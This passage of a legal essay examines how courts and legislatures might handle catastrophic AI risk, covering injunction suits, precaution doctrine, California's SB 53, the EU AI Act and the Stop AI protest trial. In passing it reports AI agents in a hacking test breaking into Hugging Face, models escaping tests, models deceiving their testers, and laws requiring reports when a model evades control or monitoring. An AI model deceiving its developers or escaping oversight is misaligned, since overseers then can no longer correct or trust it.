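Finally, the companies will say that the decision belongs to legislatures. California's law on frontier AI regulates large developers but doesn't forbid them from building better models. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that nobody can use the UCL against conduct that a statute clearly permits. The court added that a statute does not permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it, which helps the nonprofits.

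Judges may also decline a UCL case because it would require them to act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court refused to supervise staffing levels across a large group of nursing homes because a state agency already did so. The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), when it unanimously rejected a federal nuisance claim seeking to cap power companies' greenhouse gas emissions because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency.

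No agency has the equivalent job for AI, so the nonprofits can fairly say that the judge would not be interfering with a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a White House accord on superintelligence that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that the accord sets no mandatory timeline and no penalty. The companies can reply that elected officials know about the danger and have chosen not to ban anything. That reply seems stronger against a freeze on all frontier AI development than against an order to stop hacking people.

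### Writing and supervising the order

If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to write an order that the companies could understand and obey. "More capable" is difficult to define. A new model may be better at programming and worse at translation. A company can also make an existing model more capable without further training, by giving it better tools or more time to think. "Autonomous" research is also difficult to define, because AI may run 95 steps of an experiment while a person approves the other five.

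Judges can get technical help. The federal court order that settled the government's antitrust case against Microsoft in 2002 created a committee of three experts with access to the company's source code. A similar committee could agree on a set of tests and inspect AI companies' training runs, although it would have to watch five companies, all with a strong incentive to find exceptions. Even then, companies outside the case could continue developing AI.

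Money is another obstacle to any order before trial. In California, a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must guarantee compensation, up to an amount the judge sets, for the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If those losses could reach $100 billion, few nonprofits could cover more than a tiny part of them.

Public plaintiffs in California don't have to give that guarantee. If the state shows that it will probably win, California judges also presume that denying an order would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant. Several governments have requested orders. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Florida asked a state judge in September 2026 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, according to Claims Journal.

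| Plaintiff | What the order would forbid |
|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Any system more capable than the defendants' best in November 2026, and AI-run research into one |
| Florida | New OpenAI models without independent guardrails, and use of ChatGPT by minors |
| Eight states | Self-improving OpenAI models, unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
| California's attorney general | The testing practices that the state calls a public nuisance |

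The eight states' condition may amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to ensure that a model shares human values. Florida's request is easier to supervise, since an outside body would decide whether the guardrails were adequate. Florida still calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" in its motion, quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

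Florida also argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed limits of this kind. Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it added safeguards. The pause helps OpenAI argue that an order is unnecessary, but it also helps Florida argue that an order would do OpenAI little harm (a low Hd in Posner's formula). OpenAI responded that it wants policies for the whole industry, not one company. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

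California's request has the best chance of these four. The state can prove a past attack, point to specific failures of isolation and monitoring, and ask for an order that ends them. The order would help with the escaped-agent claim and might reduce some larger risks, but OpenAI could keep building more capable models as long as it tested them safely.

### The suit against slowing down

Companies that voluntarily slow AI development may face antitrust suits. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in federal court for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reported that the four plaintiffs are subscribers who say the alleged agreement to slow AI progress hurt paying customers.

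The plaintiffs' injury is small, but it fits legal doctrine better than extinction does. A customer who paid for a worse product than competition would have produced has lost money, and a court can order a refund. The plaintiffs must still prove that the companies made an agreement, because several companies can make similar public statements without one. They must also show that progress would have been faster without the agreement and that their subscriptions would have improved as a result.

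If AI companies agreed with each other to pause development, safety may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is unsafe. The AI companies could argue that they were setting a safety standard, which the law often permits, and had not agreed to stop competing. A court-ordered pause would largely avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a judge has not made an agreement with its competitors.

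## Where statutes and public law allow action on uncertain danger

Some statutes let officials act against a danger before anyone proves that it will cause harm. If a company challenges the decision, the judge checks whether the officials read the statute correctly and had good reasons, but doesn't decide for themselves how likely the harm is. Two American pollution cases from the 1970s show how much easier these rules make it to act on weak evidence.

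### Fibres in the lake and lead in the air

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and eventually discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres much like asbestos, and about 200,000 people drank water from the lake. Workers who inhaled asbestos had higher rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking the fibres was dangerous. After a 139-day trial, a judge ordered the company to stop the discharges at once, which would have closed a plant with about 3,000 workers.

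On appeal, in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), Judge Bright wrote for the Eighth Circuit that no one could say the harm was more likely than not. The government still won, because a federal water pollution law allowed it to sue over pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the court held that a reasonable medical concern was enough. But the court gave the company time to move its waste onto land instead of closing the plant immediately, because closure was certain to eliminate jobs while the cancers were uncertain.

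Bright noted in a footnote that most common-law nuisance cases about health require present harm or an immediate threat. The same evidence might therefore have failed in a nuisance suit like the one the four nonprofits have brought against AI companies.

The exact wording of the law matters a lot. Reserve's state permit prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water, and the trial judge counted a reasonable medical concern as such an effect. ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), a case summary, reports that the Eighth Circuit disagreed and upheld the company's fines only because the waste had discoloured the water.

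The second case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), concerned lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". People also absorbed lead from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm caused by car exhaust. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. The D.C. Circuit rejected both standards by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger depends on both probability and severity, so officials may act against "a lesser risk of a greater harm".

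One way to write this is to let k be the smallest expected harm that justifies action. If the possible loss is L, officials may act when its probability p satisfies

p ≥ k / L

Suppose a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is enough to allow regulation, which makes the threshold k ten expected deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths is then also enough, and so is a 1 in 800 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The judges in *Ethyl* didn't go that far. In a footnote, Wright said the principle had reasonable limits, and cited a case in which the court had let officials disregard a nuclear reactor disaster because it was improbable. He didn't say how improbable a disaster must be before officials can ignore it.

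An agency today would have less freedom than the EPA had in 1976. The *Ethyl* court deferred to the agency's reading of the statute, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance, so it could not easily use a general safety law to ban the training of powerful AI models.

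### One in a billion and one in a thousand

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court ruled that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could regulate only risks above a minimum size. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million, but its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest feasible limit.

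The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal. Only two other justices joined that passage, though a fourth agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk.

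OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, but it didn't have to show that any worker would probably die. This is the same distinction as in the heater example. Stevens also allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

OSHA might have won if it had relied on its opponents' evidence. An industry witness estimated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 15,000 per worker over six years, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. The figure is an upper bound, but it is much closer to one in a thousand than to one in a billion. OSHA rejected the estimate and insisted that nobody could quantify the benefit of lowering the limit.

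An AI regulator could make the same mistake by arguing that a model is dangerous because nobody has proved that it has no hidden aims. That argument would fail under a statute like OSHA's. Researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster is 50 times Stevens's one-in-a-thousand figure, but the regulator would still need evidence that the estimate was sound.

Congress can put the burden of proof on the company instead, and Stevens noted that it had done so for some toxic substances. A drug company, for example, must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If a licensing law required developers to show that a model had no dangerous hidden aims, a developer that couldn't tell would not get a licence. The uncertainty that defeats the hidden-misalignment claim in an ordinary lawsuit would then support the regulator. Such a law could also deny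 licences to harmless models if nobody can provide the required proof.

### A duty to study unlikely disasters

A legislature can also require officials to study a danger but leave them free to accept it. The National Environmental Policy Act, which the collider's opponents tried to use, does this for major federal actions.

In 1983 the federal National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved an experiment in which two University of California scientists would spray crops with genetically altered bacteria to protect the plants from frost. No one had yet deliberately released such organisms into the environment under NIH's rules, and a congressional report called the danger "low probability, high consequence". NIH's only recorded discussion of whether the bacteria might spread was one sentence saying that few would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival.

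In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), Judge Wright upheld an order stopping an experimental release of bacteria until NIH assessed it properly. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the bacteria would probably do damage, because the lack of a proper assessment was itself the violation. The court lifted a broader ban on approving any such release.

Plaintiffs would find it harder to get that order now. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which concerned genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court held that even when a study is missing, a plaintiff must still meet the usual test for an injunction, which includes showing irreparable harm.

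The closest analysis of what officials must study comes from a nuclear power case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to consider a terrorist attack when it licensed a spent fuel storage facility at Diablo Canyon in California, saying that an attack was too remote and that nobody could quantify the risk. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected both reasons. Officials can study how attackers might strike and what would follow without knowing how likely an attack is. The NRC was also reviewing its own security against the same threat, which made it hard to call the threat speculative. An AI developer that prepares for loss of control would have similar difficulty calling it far-fetched in court.

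Other courts have demanded less of agencies. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticises a Third Circuit decision that let the NRC ignore the risk of an airborne attack on a New Jersey reactor. The court reasoned that the effects of an attack were too remote for relicensing to count as their cause. The Ninth Circuit itself had held in *No GWEN Alliance v. Aldridge* (1988) that the Air Force need not study whether a new radio network would make nuclear war more likely. An extinction claim might resemble that case more than one about a terrorist attack on a particular building.

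In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider what would happen to spent fuel if the country never built a permanent place to bury it, rather than assume that one would be ready when needed. The court held that an agency must examine both the probability of a harmful event and its consequences, unless the probability is effectively zero. A plan to build very capable AI now and solve alignment later depends on a similar assumption that a solution will arrive in time.

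None of these cases requires an agency to choose the safer option. In the Ninth Circuit's *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2016), the Navy had to consider the risk of a terrorist attack on a planned complex in San Diego, and it won because it had done so. In 1983, the Second Circuit likewise upheld federal rules on moving radioactive material by road after New York City challenged them. Judge Newman wrote that courts in such cases review how the agency considered the gravity and probability of an accident.

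The rules on unlikely disasters became less clear in 2025, when the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations. One of them had required agencies to evaluate low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis (CEQ 1986). Even before the withdrawal, Tsuda wrote in a law review article that the National Environmental Policy Act left a gap on how to evaluate impacts of low or uncertain probability. The rule matters because the expense and politics of a full review can decide whether a project goes ahead.

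### Why private AI development escapes review

A company that trains a model with its own money normally needs no federal permit, so there is no federal action to review. The University of California was different because it received NIH research money and had agreed to follow NIH's rules. After *Heckler*, a trial judge ruled that NIH could review private firms' releases but didn't have to, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

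A data centre may need a federal permit if it uses federal land or fills a wetland. The agency issuing the permit would then study the data centre's effects on land and water. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that officials reviewing a railway for crude oil didn't have to study the drilling and refining it might encourage. An agency could use similar reasoning to ignore what the models in a data centre might later do.

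Federal funding or a military contract offers a better basis for a claim under the National Environmental Policy Act, but the Act covers only effects that come through the physical environment. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission need not consider residents' fear of another accident at Three Mile Island. An AI model that might release a pathogen could affect the physical environment, but one that might only deceive its users probably would not.

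### Precaution in European courts

The European Union's treaties make precaution a principle of environmental policy, and its courts also apply it to public health. Under the precautionary principle, officials may act against a serious risk before scientists have established that it is real or how large it is.

The leading explanation is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, which would make related human medicines useless. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, argued that the ban had no adequate scientific basis.

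The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that officials cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support, but they don't have to wait until the harm occurs or the science is conclusive. The available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, and officials must start with as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They then make a political decision about how much risk society should accept. They may reject their scientific advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

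The evidence in *Pfizer* included a Danish experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria inside live rats. The experiment was artificial, but it showed that resistance could spread this way. Experiments in which models deceive their testers could support an EU restriction in the same way, although the defendant in an American damages case might get them excluded because they are artificial. The risk that superhuman AI kills everyone is more hypothetical, because nobody can yet test the last steps. Officials could still rely on evidence for the earlier steps, such as models escaping from tests.

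The principle mainly protects officials who have chosen to act. A citizen who wants a court to force officials to act usually needs another legal basis, such as a human right.

### When a government must protect life

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, requires governments to protect people's lives. *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, shot him and killed his father. The family said the police had ignored warning signs. The European Court of Human Rights held that authorities violate the right to life if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes and did not take reasonable measures within their powers. The family lost on this point because the signs had not shown such a risk.

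The *Osman* test could fit a misuse claim against the police if a company had told them about a user's plan to kill someone. It fits a claim about hidden misalignment badly, because nobody can identify the victim or say when the danger will arrive.

The court relaxed some of these limits for climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court held by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had set no proper limit on its total emissions. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and the association didn't have to prove that a stricter policy would have prevented any particular harm. The court also rejected the argument that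 one country's emissions make too little difference to matter.

A European association could try the same argument against a government that left advanced AI unregulated. The ruling would help it answer the objection that other countries would keep building AI. But the judges relied on decades of measurements and on government-approved reports from the UN's climate panel. They also said that a threat to life must be genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and somewhat close in time. Experts disagree far more about extinction from AI than about climate change, so a claim about a government's failure to control AI agents that hack hospitals would be stronger than one about extinction.

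These human-rights duties bind governments, whereas the Hamm court's ruling in *Lliuya v. RWE* concerned a company's liability to a property owner. The United States has no close equivalent to these duties. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence.

### Sunstein's objection

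Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. If it forbids every action that might cause serious harm, it also forbids precautions, since they carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the planet. People think the principle gives guidance because they notice one of the risks and overlook the others.

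The objection is strong against a rule that officials must always act, but much weaker against *Pfizer*, where the EU court let officials weigh evidence on both sides and accepted that they could not aim for zero risk.

Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. He argues that when experts cannot assign probabilities to outcomes, it can be sensible to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call maximin. Suppose the worst result of delaying a technology is a loss of $500 billion, and the worst result of allowing it is the death of everyone. Maximin favours delay, however small the chance that everyone dies.

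He limits the principle because maximin would otherwise justify almost any precaution. The catastrophe must be more than a fantasy, officials must consider the precaution's cost, and the precaution must not create a comparable catastrophe. If experts can estimate the probabilities, officials should use them.

The dispute over AI is partly about whether forecasters' conflicting numbers count as known probabilities. The burden of a precaution matters just as much. Sunstein's principle easily supports isolating test machines, which is a small burden. A worldwide halt would need a more careful argument, because a long delay could also lead to many deaths.

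### California's definition of catastrophe

American legislatures have so far mostly required AI developers to study and disclose catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

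- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last item covers loss of control without requiring proof that it will happen. The statute sets no minimum probability, so a developer could argue that a one-in-a-billion risk isn't material.

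The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

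| Claim | What SB 53 requires of a large developer |
|---|---|
| Chatbot-harm | Almost nothing, because one death is far below the threshold |
| Escaped-agent | Assess the risk; report an escape that causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage |
| Misuse | Assess whether the model could give expert help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Hidden-misalignment | Assess whether a model could get around oversight; report some deception outside tests |
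| Extinction | Nothing separate, but an extinction caused by a model evading control would exceed the threshold |

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

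These conditions help explain why a commentator concluded that the law did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were taking a test. The state could argue that a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception, but it would also have to show that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. An incident can therefore be excellent evidence in a negligence suit without triggering the reporting duty.

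Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The main question in such a case would be whether the company did what it promised in its framework. The judge wouldn't have to decide how likely a catastrophe was. That makes the case much easier to prove, but a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less. The law sets no maximum acceptable risk and doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model.

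Members of the public can't sue for those penalties. They might try to use a violation as the "unlawful" practice in a suit under the Unfair Competition Law, though the companies would argue that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. The incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a plaintiff may not learn of a violation. Employees have a clearer right to sue if the company punishes them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

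California regulates companion chatbots under a separate law, SB 243, also in force since January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can sue, whereas the legislature left enforcement of its rules on catastrophic risk to the state.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state's attorney general will enforce the act.

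The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 went further, forbidding large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a judge might have had to decide whether a particular model's risk was unreasonable, and would have faced the same difficulties as in a negligence case. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's, so courts can mostly avoid that question.

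Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An outside auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised in its framework. That would partly answer the objection that companies report only what they choose to look for, though an auditor paid by the company may be reluctant to report problems and risk losing a client.

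The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure. Kierans and colleagues explain that it regulates some AI systems by their use, such as screening job applicants, but regulates the most capable general-purpose models for what they can do, whatever their intended use. The Act calls the dangers of these models "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its autonomy and its number of business users. Kierans and colleagues object that most of these criteria are vague.

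Providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks to consider. The Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice requires companies that follow it to analyse the risk that people will lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

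The duty to mitigate can require a company to change a model that has not yet hurt anyone. The Commission has had power to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company challenged such an order, the EU's judges would probably apply reasoning like that in *Pfizer*. Under that reasoning, the Commission would need scientific support for the risk, but it wouldn't have to prove that the model would probably cause a disaster.

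### A ban that needs no probability

A legislature can also define a dangerous thing and forbid it. A driver who breaks the speed limit can't escape a fine by showing that a crash was unlikely.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law of this kind in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not been enacted. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Because the government would have to prove that a system met the Act's definition, rather than any chance of extinction, the law would avoid the extinction claim's greatest weakness in court.

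The argument would then be about the definition. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. A broad list of traits could ban useful models that threaten nobody, while a narrow one could miss a dangerous model built in an unexpected way. Companies would also have a reason to design systems that fell just outside the list.

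Developers could challenge a ban under the Constitution, and the evidence Congress would need depends on the kind of challenge. Judges uphold most economic regulation if it has any conceivable rational basis. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Fear of losing control of superhuman AI would easily meet that standard.

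The standard is much higher for a law that restricts speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because studies had not shown that the games caused children to behave aggressively. If courts treated building an AI model as speech and applied this standard, the government would need evidence of the danger and would have to defend the forecasts that the AI ban was meant to make unnecessary. The government would therefore argue that the ban concerns what these systems can do, regardless of what they say.

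## The necessity defence and the AI protest trial

In criminal law, the necessity defence sometimes excuses people who break the law to prevent something worse. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Members of Stop AI, a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area, planned to use this defence after blocking the doors of OpenAI. In a notice about a trial planned for January 2025, the group argued that its blockades were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

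### What the defendant must prove

Under California's standard jury instruction on necessity, defendants must prove that:

- they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
- they had no adequate legal alternative;
- their act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- they actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
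- a reasonable person would have believed this too;
- they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant must prove each of these points by a preponderance of the evidence. A protester who relies on the extinction claim must therefore prove it to that standard, as a plaintiff in a civil suit would.

A judge can refuse to instruct the jury on necessity, and exclude testimony relevant only to that defence, if the evidence on any element is too weak for a reasonable jury to accept. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), police had cited a homeless man for sleeping outside in Santa Ana, and the trial judge kept his necessity defence from the jury. A California appeals court held that the jury should have heard the defence, because he had offered evidence that the city's shelters had no bed for him that night.

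English judges also rule on protesters' defences in advance. In September 2026 two climate activists received suspended sentences for spraying orange paint on an Oxford University library. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the campaign group they support, the judge had ruled out two defences before the trial: that their protest was a proportionate use of their rights, and that they believed the owner would have consented. Neither is a necessity defence, but the ruling similarly limited what a jury could consider.

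### The chained doors at OpenAI

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, which were closed that day. He told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, KQED reported. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, sat down with others in front of the doors. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused.

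Before the trial, the defence tried to make Sam Altman testify. A member of its team served him with a subpoena in November 2025 while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed the subpoena in December, although Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued when the trial opened, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last* (2026).

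The defendant may not have needed Altman to testify. One of her reasons for the blockade was his statement that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". The remark would probably have been hearsay if she had offered it to prove that AI is dangerous, because her opponent was the state, not Altman. But she could have testified that she had heard it, to explain why she feared AI and why that fear was reasonable.

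The trial opened on June 1, 2026. Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. On June 9 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Judge Michael Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. With credits, she had to serve seven days, starting on August 14. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

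### What the verdict decided

Press reports don't establish whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue it, but Kaufmyn was still saying "if we get the necessity defense". The prosecutor's announcement of the verdict doesn't mention the defence.

Two later reports suggest that the jury heard at least part of the argument. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the verdict surprised her "given the testimony we had" from Stuart Russell, her expert witness. About five weeks before her trial, a federal judge had barred Russell from discussing extinction in *Musk v. Altman*. His evidence would have been far more relevant to a necessity defence, and it is hard to see why else a trespassing case would have needed an AI expert. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), published by the Israeli news site ynet, also reported that the jury was not persuaded that her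 fear justified breaking the law. But a judge can hear a defendant's evidence and then decide that it is too weak to put the defence to the jury. The coverage also does not make clear what, if anything, Russell told the jurors about extinction.

Before the trial, Stop AI said it would be the first in which ordinary jurors "are asked about the extinction threat that AI poses to humanity". The verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought about that threat. If Begert refused the defence, they decided only whether Kaufmyn had committed the four offences. If he allowed it, they could have rejected it because she failed to prove just one of its elements. A juror could have believed that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and still voted to convict because Kaufmyn could have protested from the sidewalk. Jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict, and a verdict doesn't bind later courts.

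### Protesters who claimed necessity before

Federal courts in California would have rejected the defence at the outset in many protest cases. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the walls and disrupted its work to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law that is not the target of their protest. Schoon and the others had no objection to the rules against obstructing a tax office, whereas people who sat at segregated lunch counters broke the rule they opposed.

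The court gave three reasons. A lawful government policy does not count as a harm under the necessity defence. Disrupting a tax office could not end the policy, because someone else would still have to change it. And protesters always have a legal alternative, because they can try to persuade Congress.

*Schoon* doesn't bind California's state courts, where prosecutors charged Kaufmyn. It also fits her case imperfectly, because she objected to a private company's conduct and the protesters blocked that company's doors. The second and third reasons given in *Schoon* still apply to her. Locking an empty office on a Saturday doesn't stop a model from training in a distant data centre, and legislators could restrict AI development.

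Washington State's Supreme Court took a much more generous view in a climate case, *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). In 2016 George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. The trial judge agreed to let him argue necessity, but an appeals court ruled that protesters always have lawful alternatives. The state Supreme Court disagreed and let the defence go forward. It held that a lawful alternative has to be reasonable, and that a jury could decide whether the alternatives were reasonable if the defendant had evidence that lawful efforts had repeatedly failed.

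Stop AI could have offered similar evidence. In September 2024, five months before the blockade, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. But a defendant in California must prove an emergency, which Taylor did not have to do because Washington's necessity test has no separate emergency requirement.

In California, a defendant also cannot claim necessity for interfering with another person's constitutional right. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), an appeals court refused the defence to people who had demonstrated at an abortion clinic for this reason. If courts accept AI companies' argument that building a model is protected speech, prosecutors could use *Garziano* against anyone who blocks an AI laboratory.

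### Testing the extinction claim

A protester who fears extinction easily meets some elements of the necessity defence. Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail, so she evidently believed in the danger, and she did nothing to create that danger.

The comparison of dangers also favours her if the blockade reduced the risk of human extinction at all. Suppose it reduced that risk by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average, and the protest put hardly anyone at risk. But the same calculation would excuse far worse crimes, such as killing one person to reduce the risk by the same amount, so the other elements of the defence have to limit its scope.

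A defendant can show that she reasonably feared extinction without proving that it is probable, and the surveys of AI researchers and the company leaders' warnings would help her. Stop AI's members also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%, KQED reports. However, the instruction requires that a reasonable person would have believed that the crime was *necessary to prevent* the harm. A defendant who reasonably fears superhuman AI may still have no good reason to think that padlocking a closed office will prevent it.

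A prosecutor could also question whether Kaufmyn herself believed that. She and her co-defendants said they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause. In an interview from jail, she also gave other reasons for the protest, including surveillance, lost jobs and the use of AI in war, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She could reply that the blockade would prevent extinction through publicity, which would lead voters and governments to act. That is a sensible theory of protest, but it depends on the political process that *Schoon* treated as the lawful alternative.

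### Why a real danger may not be an emergency

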